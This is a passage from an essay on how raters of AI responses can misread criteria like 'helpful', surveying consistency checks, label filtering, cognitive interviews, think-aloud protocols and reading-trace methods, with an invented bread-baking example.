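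### Why a steady reading passes every consistency check

Their argument about different readings doesn't depend on these numbers. They describe four kinds of consistency check, and a rater who reads "helpful" as "supportive" can pass all of them. This rater picks the warm reply to the bread question again a month later, and still picks it when the question is reworded or the order of the two replies is swapped. On other pairs meant to test the same quality, the rater again prefers the warmer reply. The labels reflect a real and stable preference about a quality the designers didn't ask about.

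Ghafouri and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient. They propose three levels of checking and say the two cheaper ones, based on repeated and reworded items, can't detect this problem. The third includes interviews with 10 to 20 raters and tests for items that work differently across groups (differential item functioning). It adds at least 50% to the cost of labelling.

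They also answer the objection that inconsistent answers are just inattention, replying that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and topic. To the objection that checking costs too much, they reply that even a small set of repeated items helps, and they suggest 15 to 20 per rater. That is enough to spot someone who guesses, but a measured consistency of 70% on 20 items has a standard error of about 10 points.

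Better statistical models, such as those that give each rater their own parameters, may not solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a rater who has no opinion and one who misreads a criterion need different remedies, and that a single noise model would hide this difference. The worked case also shows that a model fitted only to raters' labels might separate two groups that follow opposite rules, but identifying the rule the designers intended would require outside information.

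They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data companies train on, or how much they affect the resulting models. PluriHarms can't show how often raters misread a criterion, because Li and colleagues told raters to use their own values, so there was almost no intended reading for them to miss.

### Removing the raters who disagree

Many teams treat disagreement with other raters as a sign of poor work. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a set of rated AI responses, the vendor removed annotations from people who "consistently had low agreement with others". For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) filtered individual labels instead. They kept the three most similar of up to five scores for each pair of responses, then dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. These steps raised weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises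 large disagreements more heavily, from 0.49 to 0.84. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.88. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used similar filtering on the larger *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset of 40,476 samples and reported 0.89, which they credit partly to removing outliers.

This kind of filtering helps if the outliers are careless mistakes. But suppose five people judge the bread pair on the same scale, from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better). Two raters with the intended reading give −2 and −2, and three who want warmth give 1, 2 and 2. The rule keeps only the last three scores and records B as the better response, with close agreement. The filtered data doesn't show that two raters preferred A.

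The effect on training can be large. When 60% of raters hold the other reading, the reward model in the earlier calculation scores the wrong response higher by 0.26. Two raters agree on about 51% of separating pairs, which is low enough that someone might investigate. If the team removes the 40% who hold the intended reading, agreement between raters rises to 70%, but the wrong response's lead grows to 1.50 and raters' agreement with the designers drops from 46% to 30%.

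A filter based on each rater's overall agreement rate may miss a minority who read the instructions differently if the two readings rarely lead to different choices. When they lead to different choices on one pair in ten, the two groups' overall agreement rates differ by less than a percentage point. Filtering individual labels is riskier because it removes the minority's votes on the pairs where the readings differ.

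More sophisticated ways of combining labels have the same weakness. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, split 80/20 between two groups, and varied how often the groups disagreed. It tested majority voting and four statistical models that estimate each rater's reliability. All five methods got worse at recovering the minority's answers as the groups disagreed more often, because they treat departures from the consensus as mistakes. The paper's proposed method recovers a separate answer for each group, but it requires knowing each rater's group, and the designers would still have to work out which group had read the instructions as intended.

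## Cognitive interviews

If raters all misread the instructions in the same way, comparing their labels can't reveal it, but asking them what they took the instructions to mean might. Survey researchers have a standard procedure for this called the cognitive interview, in which a person answers a draft question and an interviewer asks how they understood it and how they reached their answer. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from surveys, so most of what follows about preference labels is inference.

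### Ordinary words in survey questions

The method dates from the 1980s, when survey researchers began to borrow from cognitive psychology. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong explain in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a University of Michigan guide, that researchers need to study the thinking behind an answer to find the source of an error in it. William Belson, a British researcher, had already interviewed people a second time about survey questions they had answered. In *The Design and Understanding of Survey Questions* (1981), he reported that many had understood everyday terms differently than the question writers intended.

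Sometimes the respondent notices the ambiguity. Frederick Conrad, a survey methodologist at Michigan, describes someone who was asked whether they had more than one job last week. They had babysat for two families and wanted to know if that was one job or two. The survey counted it as one job with two employers. A rater working alone from a PDF has nobody to ask when a similar question comes up.

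More often, people answer without noticing a problem. Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, studied 131 interviews about tobacco use. They asked people how they had interpreted expressions such as "smoking" and "every day", then asked the survey questions again with standard definitions. If someone's answer changed, their first interpretation had probably affected their original answer. Interpretations varied surprisingly widely and often differed from the researchers', even for a question about whether someone had smoked more than 100 cigarettes. Going over the definitions with an interviewer didn't always resolve the misunderstandings.

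Misreading a question doesn't always change the answer. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, imagine a survey question, "Do you own a car?", that is meant to include small trucks and SUVs. Respondents who leave those out answer wrongly only if they own a small truck or SUV and no other car. Similarly, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean supportive mislabels a pair of responses only when the intended meaning would give a different label. If interviewers chose pairs at random, they would therefore spend most of their time on pairs that get the same label under either reading.

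### Running a study with raters

Interviewees should come from the pool that will produce the labels. The designers' colleagues are easier to recruit, but they probably already know what "helpful" is supposed to mean. A vendor asked for volunteers may send its best people, so a random or deliberately varied sample is safer. Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, used a deliberately varied sample to develop a questionnaire about chance discoveries on platforms such as TikTok and Spotify. Their 27 interviewees differed in age, education, country of birth and command of English. This variety helped the researchers discover that people with weaker English did not understand "hidden gem", and they added an explanation.

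Cibelli Hibben and de Jong recommend interviews of about an hour, at most three a day per interviewer, and at least two rounds of a week or more each. An hour covers only a few preference pairs, so designers must decide beforehand which readings to tell apart. Sci-Ops' *Cognitive interviews*, a chapter on research methods, suggests writing down how people are meant to process a question, along with every alternative the researchers can think of. Each alternative becomes a code for sorting answers, and the researchers write interview questions whose answers would fit one code or another. For the bread pair, the codes could include "solves the problem", "informative", "supportive", "longer" and "judged the whole exchange". The list also needs an "other" code, since analysts easily miss anything they have no code for.

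The rater and interviewer then look at the pairs together. The rater labels each pair as they would on a normal shift, perhaps thinking aloud, and the interviewer follows up with prepared questions, called probes. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong advise recording the conversation so that analysts can check it when notes conflict. Notes should separate the rater's own words from the interviewer's interpretation. Conrad and Blair (2004) make a similar separation in *Aspects of Data Quality in Cognitive Interviews*, because otherwise it's hard to know whether a finding came from the interviewee or from the team's later discussion.

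Binst and Smets ran three rounds of nine interviews. After each round, they coded the transcripts, listed what each person had said about each question, summarised the lists and revised the wording. They dropped "novel", which some people didn't understand, and "new", which people too often took to mean "unusual", and asked instead about items a person "had not seen before". They left some differences in interpretation alone, such as how "interest" differs from "curiosity", because either interpretation fitted what they wanted to measure.

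Binst and Smets's questionnaire asked whether people had come across something they weren't looking for. Some had opened an app to be entertained, saw a funny video and counted it as what they were looking for, because they were judging the session and not the video. More specific wording helped, but Binst and Smets still call this the hardest misunderstanding to solve in that part of the questionnaire. Safety raters in Oesterling and colleagues' study similarly judged a whole conversation instead of the model's reply.

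Revised wording needs testing too. In the last round of interviews, one woman took "outside my typical preferences" to mean content she would rather not see, and the researchers changed "outside" to "different from". They used the new phrase in the finished questionnaire without another round.

Binst and Smets call their approach *reparative*, a term from Gordon Willis, who wrote several standard guides to cognitive interviewing. Reparative interviewing changes the wording until people interpret it as intended, while *descriptive* interviewing only documents how they interpret it. A lab will usually want to repair its instructions before it collects labels. If it has already collected them, descriptive interviews can still help it work out what the labels measure. Raters should judge new pairs of responses in these interviews, since they are unlikely to remember why they chose one response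 over another weeks earlier.

### A script for the bread pair

The script below is an invented example that uses the two answers about dense bread. The interviewer first explains that the interview tests the instructions, not the rater, and that nothing the rater says will affect their pay or quality score. The rater then uses the usual instructions and screen to label the bread pair and a second pair, which consists of a dry list of twenty tips and a short, kind note. The interviewer then asks about the bread pair.

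| | Probe | Kind | What it can bring out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In your own words, what was the task asking you to do?" | Paraphrase | What the rater kept from the instructions |
| 2 | "What led you to the response you picked?" | Reasons | The deciding quality, before the interviewer has named any |
| 3 | "When you compared these two, what did 'more helpful' mean to you?" | Meaning | The sense in which the rater took the word |
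| 4 | "What did you take into account, and what did you leave out?" | Scope | Whether tone, length or the user's message counted |
| 5 | "How sure were you, and why?" | Confidence | Qualities that pulled in opposite directions |
| 6 | "What would the other response have needed for you to pick it?" | Hypothetical change | The quality the rater found missing |
| 7 | "Suppose B had the same ten tips but no reassurance. Which would you pick?" | Hypothetical change | Whether warmth decided the choice |
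| 8 | "Suppose you learned that adding flour makes a loaf denser. Would you keep your choice?" | Hypothetical change | Whether the rater knew about the bad tip, and whether it matters to them |

The last two probes are for raters who chose B. Raters who chose A still need the first six, since they may have picked it only because it is short.

The broad questions come first because the later ones reveal what the designers care about. Raters can easily infer from Probe 8 that B contains a mistake, so a rater who still sticks with B is probably not using the intended reading. Switching to A is less informative, because the rater may have had the intended reading but not known about flour, or may just be taking the hint.

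Suppose two raters both chose B, and the designers' instructions define "helpful" as "correctly solves the user's stated problem". Here are two invented answers to probe 3:

| Answer | What the interviewer learns |
|---|---|
| "I pictured someone who's fed up with baking. The second one cheers them up. The first is right, I suppose, but it's cold." | The rater noticed that A was right and chose warmth anyway, which exposes a supportive reading |
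| "Helpful means it correctly solves the user's stated problem, and B did that better." | Very little, because the rater has repeated the definition |

The second rater may have understood the instruction as intended but missed the flour tip, or may have wanted as many tips as possible and learned the official phrase. To tell which, the interviewer could ask what solving the problem would look like for this user, and could also check the rater's choice in the other pair. If the rater chose the dry list over the kind note there, they may have been counting tips in the bread pair too.

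### How many interviews are enough?

Blair and Conrad give a formula for the chance that a series of interviews brings a problem to light at least once. Let p be the share of raters who hold a particular reading, d the chance that an interview with one of them reveals it, and n the number of interviews. A single interview reveals the reading with probability pd, so all n interviews miss it with probability (1 − pd)^n. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

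P = 1 − (1 − pd)^n.

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − pd), rounded up. For a 95% chance, the designers need this many interviews:

| Share of raters with the reading (p) | Always revealed (d = 1) | Revealed half the time (d = 0.5) | Revealed one time in five (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 19 | 49 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 | 16 |

Agreement rates can't detect an unintended reading that nearly all raters share, but this kind is the easiest to find by interview. Even if only one interview in five reveals it, 16 interviews are enough.

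The University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007) gives 5 to 15 interviews per round as normal practice. With 15 interviews and d = 0.5, designers have a 91% chance of detecting a reading held by 30% of raters, but only 54% if 10% hold it. In the earlier calculation, a 30% minority was enough to reverse the ranking of two responses, and a study of the usual size has a good chance of detecting a reading that common. The 10 to 20 interviews that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest seem reasonable for the same reason.

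*Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) tested a translated questionnaire on AI explanations in interviews with five students and made only minor changes. Finding little to fix in five interviews is weak evidence that the wording is clear. If an interview has a 50% chance of revealing a misreading that the participant holds, five interviews will miss a misreading held by 30% of people 44% of the time.

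The formula assumes that interviewees are a random sample and that the interviews are independent. An interviewer who has heard "supportive" three times may start listening for it and overlook something else. Nobody can measure p and d separately, as Blair and Conrad point out, so the table is more useful for planning than for drawing conclusions afterwards.

They also tested the effect of sample size. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately damaged the wording of each. Ten interviewers who hadn't been told about the damage conducted 90 interviews, and coders counted 210 distinct problems in them. The researchers then drew random samples of different sizes from the 90 interviews. Samples of five revealed 47 problems on average, less than a quarter of the total. It took 20 interviews to find half the problems and 50 to find 80%. Small samples did better at revealing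 problems that experts considered serious, but with 25 interviews, about a fifth of those were still more likely to be missed than found.

These figures may be too pessimistic for a study of rating instructions. Some of the 210 problems could be false alarms, and in a large sample, rare false alarms add to the count just as rare real problems do. The interviews also averaged 34 minutes for 60 questions, or about half a minute per question. Spending an hour on one instruction and a few pairs allows far more follow-up, which should raise d.

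Cognitive interviews give only a rough estimate of how common a reading is. If three of 15 raters describe a supportive reading, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all raters who hold it runs from about 4% to 48%, even if interviews always reveal it. If none of the 15 describes it, as many as 18% of raters could still hold it, or 36% if interviews reveal it only half the time. Putting written questions to more raters would give a better estimate.

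### False alarms and disagreement between analysts

Interviewers can also find misreadings that aren't there. In Conrad and Blair's 2004 study, eight interviewers each held five interviews about a 49-question survey. Four were experienced and worked as they normally would. The researchers trained the other four, who had less experience, in *conditional probing*, which means probing only when the interviewee shows a sign of trouble, such as a long pause. Four coders then listened to all 40 recordings and judged where problems had occurred.

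Interviewers and coders often disagreed about the same recorded answer. Kappa for whether there was a problem at all was only 0.31. It was 0.24 for the experienced interviewers and 0.38 for those using conditional probing. Problems reported by at least one coder averaged 0.42 per question, but those reported by at least two averaged only 0.09, and those reported by all four averaged 0.004, or about one in a hundred of all reported problems.

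The experienced interviewers reported one and a half times as many problems as the conditional group and probed about four times as often. In 36% of their probes, they asked what a term meant when the interviewee had shown no sign of misunderstanding it, compared with 5% for the conditional group. Conrad and Blair suspect that such probes produce ambiguous evidence, since a person can understand a word well enough to answer a question and still define it badly. But the two groups also differed in experience and education, so probing alone may not fully explain the gap in agreement.

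The same pair's 2009 article, *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, also found low agreement, though agreement was higher with conditional probing. When interviewers probed beyond what people had said, they tended to see problems that most judges listening to the recordings did not. Even so, the judges reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed repair. For a lab, this suggests that interviews are more useful for identifying instructions that cause trouble than for classifying individual raters.

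Conditional probing has a serious drawback for detecting misread instructions, because the interviewer asks only after seeing signs of trouble. A rater who confidently takes "helpful" to mean supportive has no reason to pause, so the interviewer would never ask. Blair and Conrad make the same point about surveys, where people who misunderstand a question just answer it, without the visible difficulty of people who don't understand it. It therefore seems better to ask every rater what the criterion meant to them and accept some ambiguous answers.

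The phrasing of a probe matters a great deal. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to leading or open probes in a test of a health survey, and analysed 67 of the interviews. One survey question asked how important it was that people are judged by their own actions and not those of their relatives. The leading probe asked whether the person had thought "primarily about the judgments of strangers", an interpretation the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely. The open probe asked who they had pictured doing the judging.

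| Response to the probe | Leading probes | Open probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave it along with another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Said no without giving another | 41.6% | Not applicable |

When the interviewer suggested the unlikely interpretation, people were four times as likely to give it as their only one and about twice as likely to mention it at all. Part of the difference in the third row comes from the design, since people can answer a leading probe with a plain "no". With leading probes, people without a bachelor's degree accepted the suggestion 53% of the time, compared with 31% for graduates. With open probes, the two groups were closer, at 21% and 26%.

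An interviewer who asks "Did you pick B because it was kinder?" can therefore expect answers that suggest a supportive reading of the instructions, even from raters who didn't read them that way. The Sci-Ops chapter says closed questions can be an efficient check, but this experiment suggests saving them for confirming something the rater has already said. Probes 7 and 8 in the bread script carry the same risk, so their answers should count for less than what the rater volunteered earlier.

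Analysts might also agree more if asked a narrower question. In the 2025 experiment, pairs of coders judged whether each person had accepted, rejected or replaced a specific interpretation, and their kappa was 0.83. The 2004 coders had to decide whether an answer revealed any kind of problem. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast is a reason to have two people independently code which reading of "helpful" each rater expressed, rather than whether the rater "had a problem".

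### What raters can't or won't report

Preference judgements are hard to study through interviews. In their 2004 chapter, Conrad and Blair explain that people can report thoughts that pass through working memory one at a time, such as counting doctor's visits, but are worse at explaining why they did something or how they arrived at a preference. Blair and Conrad add that when people draw on a judgement they already hold, they may be able to say only "I just know that".

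Experienced raters probably form many such judgements. Someone who has compared thousands of responses may see at a glance that B is better and make up a reason when asked. A rater who always picks the longer answer to save time may sincerely say that they look for correct answers, and d for that shortcut could be close to zero. An interviewer can avoid some of these problems by asking about things the rater can observe. For example, instead of asking "Why did you pick B?", which makes the rater guess at the reasons for a past judgement, the interviewer can ask "Which would you pick if B were half as long?" and have the rater make a new one.

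Raters also have a reason to give the official answer. Survey respondents seldom lose money by misunderstanding a question, but raters may have passed a test on the guidelines and may fear losing work if they seem not to know them. Some will recite the definition, as the second rater in the bread example does. Using an interviewer from outside the vendor and promising that answers won't affect anyone's quality score might help, though raters have no particular reason to believe the promise. Comparing what raters say with what they choose is safer. If a rater defines "helpful" exactly as the designers do but repeatedly picks the warmer response when it is less correct, they aren't using that definition to choose.

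Being interviewed can also change how raters work. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that interviewees are likely to think harder about questions than ordinary respondents do. A rater with an interviewer beside them may read the guidelines properly for the first time and catch the flour tip they would otherwise have skimmed past. But Binst and Smets noticed that many people paid no attention to their introduction even with a researcher sitting next to them.

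### Interviews about annotation instructions

Published annotation projects tend to check their instructions in other ways. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined how machine-learning papers in social computing described their human labels. Only 43% of the papers reported giving annotators definitions or examples, and 47% didn't provide enough information to tell. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (2021) treats testing instructions on a small group before scaling up as good practice, but it looks for data showing that annotators apply them consistently. Annotators who all misread the instructions in the same way would also produce consistent labels.

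*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, describes its checks in more detail. Several researchers reviewed and revised the instructions, annotators started in groups with the most confident first, and the team updated the guide after each batch. But researchers who review each other's wording already know what it is supposed to mean, and confident annotators may be the least likely to ask questions.

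*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) comes closer to cognitive interviewing. Its researchers sat in while annotators discussed their disagreements, noted why each person had chosen a label, asked about their thinking when something was unclear, and refined the labels over successive rounds. This could work well when annotators understand a label differently, since they would soon find out. But annotators who all share a reading have no disagreement to discuss, so to find that shared reading, an interviewer also has to ask about the pairs on which everyone agreed.

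## Think-aloud protocols and records of how raters read

In a think-aloud session, a rater says whatever comes to mind while reading and choosing between responses. The transcript, or protocol, may show which qualities the rater considered before they had a choice to justify, whereas an interviewer who asks why they chose a response gets an explanation composed afterwards. Nearly all the evidence on the method comes from studies of puzzles, consumer choices and essay scoring. Essay scoring most resembles preference labelling, because essay raters also apply written criteria to texts.

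### What people can say without changing their thinking

The standard account comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. People keep the few things they are attending to in short-term memory and can report them directly. They have to retrieve or infer everything else. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report:

1. The speaker voices thoughts that are already in words, such as the digits in a mental sum. This should change neither the thinking nor its speed.
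2. The speaker puts something else into words, such as an image. This takes time but should leave the course of the thinking alone.
3. The speaker has to select, explain or infer something, such as a reason. This draws attention to things they might have ignored, so it can change the outcome.

Raters who are required to explain a choice have to give a reason whether or not it played any part in the choice, while a rater who mutters "this one's so short" is voicing a passing thought.

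Ericsson and Simon review experiments that fit this account. In one, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people thinking aloud took about 50% longer. Asking for reasons had a larger effect. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, people who had to justify each move found shorter solutions. A follow-up found the same improvement when people formed their reasons silently, so the improvement seems to come from forming reasons rather than saying them aloud.

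Right after a short task, people still have some of their thinking in short-term memory. After many similar items, their memories of the items interfere with each other, and a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" lets them answer with how they think the tasks should be done. For a rater, that probably means the guidelines. It's therefore better to ask about one pair, immediately after the rater judges it. Practiced raters also report less, because automatic steps no longer pass through short-term memory.

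### A session on preference pairs

The rater should first label some pairs silently on the usual screen, so the designers can compare the results with the spoken session. The rater then warms up by thinking aloud on another task, such as multiplying 17 by 45. Ericsson and Simon use this example to illustrate what passes through short-term memory, including the carried 3, the partial product 315 and the answer, 765. The rater should say these kinds of things aloud, without explaining how multiplication works. After a practice pair, the rater moves on to the real ones, which should include separating pairs.

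The instruction could be "Say whatever you're thinking as you read and choose, and don't explain it to me." By contrast, Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, told essay raters to explain their scores as well as voice their thoughts. He otherwise said little, but prompted them to keep talking after ten seconds of silence. Remote sessions seem feasible. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) used the method in person and online, with 201 people answering trick questions across two studies, and thinking aloud did not disrupt their performance.

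Think-aloud transcripts are long. Lumley's four raters each produced between 10,350 and 17,500 words on 24 short texts, or roughly 430 to 730 words per text. His transcripts mark whether the rater was reading from the text, quoting the scoring guide or commenting. Without those marks, a rater who reads the word "helpful" off the screen could appear to be applying the helpfulness criterion.

Here is an invented transcript for the bread pair, where the designers mean "correctly solves the user's stated problem".

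| What the rater says | Where the words come from | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "Let it double in size. Okay. Bit abrupt." | Response A, then own comment | Tone (not in the instructions), against A |
| "Everyone bakes a few dense ones. Aw, true." | Response B, then own comment | Tone (not in the instructions), for B |
| "More flour if it's sticky. Is that right? Anyway, ten tips, great." | Response B, then own comment | Correctness (in the instructions), raised and dropped; amount of advice (not in the instructions), for B |
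| "Correctly solves the problem. Yeah, B solves it." | Instructions, then own comment | Official wording, with no new reason |

In a simple count of remarks, this rater would appear to have considered correctness, perhaps twice. Coders therefore need to record which response each remark favours and whether the rater's choice followed it. If a rater mentions tone on pair after pair and chooses the warmer response even when it's less correct, the rater is probably reading the instructions as asking for support. Silence about a criterion is weaker evidence, since people tend to report less than researchers would like.

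Remarks that the rater volunteers deserve the most weight. Ericsson and Simon compare a person who says "yes" when asked about a particular subgoal, one who names it when asked whether they had any subgoals, and one who mentions it unprompted. The last is the strongest evidence because it is the hardest to produce without having thought of the subgoal.

Lumley's coding scheme had 174 codes. A second coder checked 300 coding decisions from five texts and agreed with 94% of them. Coders of cognitive interviews, who faced a broader question, agreed far less.

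### Does talking change the choice?

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03, indistinguishable from zero), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. All kinds of reporting tended to slow people down.

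This is good support for Ericsson and Simon, but an average near zero can hide effects on particular tasks, and measuring performance requires a standard of success, which matters of taste may not have. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested four tasks and found that thinking aloud changed accuracy in two of them, simple addition and a choice between two gambles. The gambles result is more worrying for preference data, because raters giving preferences also weigh two options against each other.

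Asking for reasons can change preferences as well as puzzle solutions. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students judge strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than those who did not. In a teaching version of the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel give average correlations with the experts of nearly 0.6 without reasons and under 0.2 with them. In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose college courses. Giving reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion, as did evaluating every attribute of every course, so walking raters through a list of criteria before they choose could also distort their choices.

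Agreement with experts is a debatable measure of taste, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let 43 students choose a poster to take home and later asked how satisfied they were with it. In the control group, 95% chose a Monet or a Van Gogh over a humorous poster. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, 64% did, and this group was less satisfied with its choices about three weeks later. The researchers think people focus on qualities that are easy to put into words, adopt the attitude those qualities imply, and later drift back to their original one.

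Asking for reasons could also hide a different reading. Suppose a rater normally chooses the warm bread answer. When the interviewer asks why, "it's correct" may be easier to defend than "it felt kind", so the rater chooses the short answer during the session and goes back to warm ones in production. The students in the poster experiment wrote reasons before choosing and did not think aloud, so the result is evidence against asking for reasons, not against thinking aloud. Experienced raters may be less affected. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot.

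Designers can test whether thinking aloud changes raters' choices by randomly assigning raters to two groups, one silent and one thinking aloud, and giving both the same pairs. Small sessions will reveal only large shifts. With 200 labels per group, the difference between the groups' choices has a standard error of about five percentage points, or more once the calculation accounts for each rater giving several labels.

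### Can people report what decided their choice?

The best-known case against verbal reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". Participants' explanations were no more accurate than observers' guesses.

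Ericsson and Simon reply that such studies asked for information that people had never attended to. Participants had to explain their actions, often some time afterwards, and could only infer the reasons. People who report their thoughts as they occur don't need to make that inference. Russo and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since retrospective reports showed substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four of their tasks. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson later conceded that the 1977 claims went too far.

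The reply defends thinking aloud only for things that people notice. A rater who follows the rule "take the longer one" may well say so while choosing. But if length sways the rater without their noticing, it won't appear in any protocol, however well the interviewer runs the session.

Ericsson and Simon also distrust questions about imagined situations, such as how someone would have reacted to a story without certain passages. The interview question "Which would you pick if B were half as long?" is of this kind, because the rater has to predict a judgement. It is safer to show the rater a version of B that is half as long.

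### Essay raters applying a scoring guide

Lumley studied raters of an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. He chose four experienced, consistently reliable raters from a pool of 65. They scored each text from 0 to 5 on four criteria, first rating 24 texts silently and then another 24 while thinking aloud.

By the usual measures, the raters shared an understanding of the guide. Correlations between pairs of raters' scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, and 89% of their 3,747 coded comments on the criteria were about features named in the guide. The protocols still showed that raters interpreted the criterion "task fulfilment and appropriacy", which covers relevance, clarity and vocabulary, differently. One task asked people to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, but two people explained why they deserved a house instead.

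| Rater | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant, lowest score given (1) | Irrelevant, same score |
| 2 | Irrelevant, scored 2 | Also off the task, but longer, scored 3 |
| 3 | Concerned about clarity, not relevance | Concerned about clarity, not relevance |
| 4 | No problem with relevance | Penalised as irrelevant |

The raters' training had covered relevance, and their notes included an instruction to be tolerant. Rater 2 reread those notes aloud but still marked the second letter down. This is discouraging for designers who plan to fix a vague criterion by adding a paragraph of guidance. However, Lumley chose texts because their scores were surprising, so such conflicts are probably less common in ordinary scoring.

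Another protocol showed a rater marking a letter down for being short, though length wasn't in the scoring guide. Rater 3 found that the 90-word letter fitted the description for a 4, but said, "I feel like I can't give it a four", because there wasn't enough in it. She looked for somewhere to take marks off, tried organisation, and finally lowered another score for "a couple of spelling errors". In a written justification, she might have mentioned only the spelling. Her concern had some basis, since the task asked for at least 100 words.

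Lumley concludes that raters form an overall impression and then use the guide's wording to justify it. His instruction to explain each score may have produced some of that justification, but it can't easily account for the scores that conflicted with the guide or the rater's evident discomfort in giving them. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* summarises a series of studies which found that essay raters who differed in how closely they agreed with others also differed in which aspects of the essays they attended to and how they made decisions.

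Barkaoui (2011) reviewed 16 earlier think-aloud studies in *Think-aloud protocols in research on essay rating* and found that none had measured whether the method changed the ratings. Barkaoui's own study had 25 raters, 11 novices and 14 experienced teachers. Each used one scoring scale to rate 12 essays silently and then 12 others while thinking aloud. Two weeks later, they did the same with a second scale. One scale had a single overall score and the other had five separate scores.

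Raters who scored strictly in silence also tended to score strictly while thinking aloud, with a correlation of 0.83. But severity shifted by a statistically significant amount in 10 of 50 possible cases, compared with the two or three expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Scores also became slightly less predictable when raters thought aloud. The silent round always came first and used different essays, so the order of the rounds or the content of the essays could explain part of these changes.

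Nineteen of the 25 raters thought that talking hadn't affected their scores, but seven said it had changed how they did the task, and seven said it had lowered their confidence. Nine said they couldn't voice all their thoughts, and six of them were experienced, which fits Ericsson and Simon's point about automatic steps. Seven seemed to be speaking to an audience, although they had been told to talk as if to themselves.

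Barkaoui also suggests that reading aloud helps raters spot small errors but makes it harder to grasp the whole text. Like an interviewer's presence, reading aloud could therefore make raters' slips look rarer than they are on a normal shift.

### Mouse tracking and other silent records

Researchers can also record where raters look without asking them to say anything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* did this for 1,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Its dataset, PreferRead, covers 300 people who judged ten pairs each, with three people per pair. The screen blurred all the text, and participants moved the mouse over words to reveal them. This method is cheaper than eye tracking and works remotely, but it slows people down, and the study had no comparison group reading unblurred text.

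Participants returned to a section they had already read in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, to the rejected response in 25.4% and to the prompt in 26.1%. The paper describes returns to the prompt as rare, though they were about as common as returns to the rejected response. Raters who didn't return to the prompt may still have considered the user's problem, since prompts averaged 84 words, which many people can keep in mind.

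The skipping is more useful for interpreting labels. Participants skipped an average of about 22 words in rejected responses and 16 in chosen ones, mostly towards the end. If a rater chose B in the bread pair without uncovering its last, harmful tip, the designers have good reason to suspect a slip before a different interpretation of the instructions. If the rater spent several seconds on the tip and still chose B, such a slip is less likely, although the rater may not know what extra flour does.

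Designers could also use reading records to answer narrower questions. A click log would have shown whether Anthropic's raters ever opened the broken web links in responses they preferred. If records show that a safety rater barely looked at a harmless reply before marking it unsafe, the rater may have been judging the user's message instead.

However, the attention a rater gives a passage doesn't show whether they approve of it. One PreferRead participant, comparing suggestions for flavouring beef patties, lingered on a bizarre claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and chose the response that contained it. They may have found the claim funny, or been puzzled by it and chosen the response for another reason. Similarly, a rater who wants information and one who wants kindness could both read all of B and choose it, leaving almost identical traces.

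Reading behavior differed slightly between raters who agreed and those who disagreed. Pairs who disagreed moved between sections of the text 2.56 times on average, compared with 2.42 for pairs who agreed. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and going back and forth between the two responses was more common among them. The researchers suggest flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure and unusually fast readers as possibly careless, but neither flag would identify a careful rater who interprets the instructions differently.

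PreferRead also asked participants to pick a reason for each choice from a short list. One option was "More Helpful", which doesn't show what a rater took "helpful" to mean. It would be better to use the reading record to decide which passages to ask about. Immediately after a choice, an interviewer could point to a passage the rater had lingered on and ask what they were thinking there, while some of those thoughts may still be in short-term memory.

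## Written questions put to many raters

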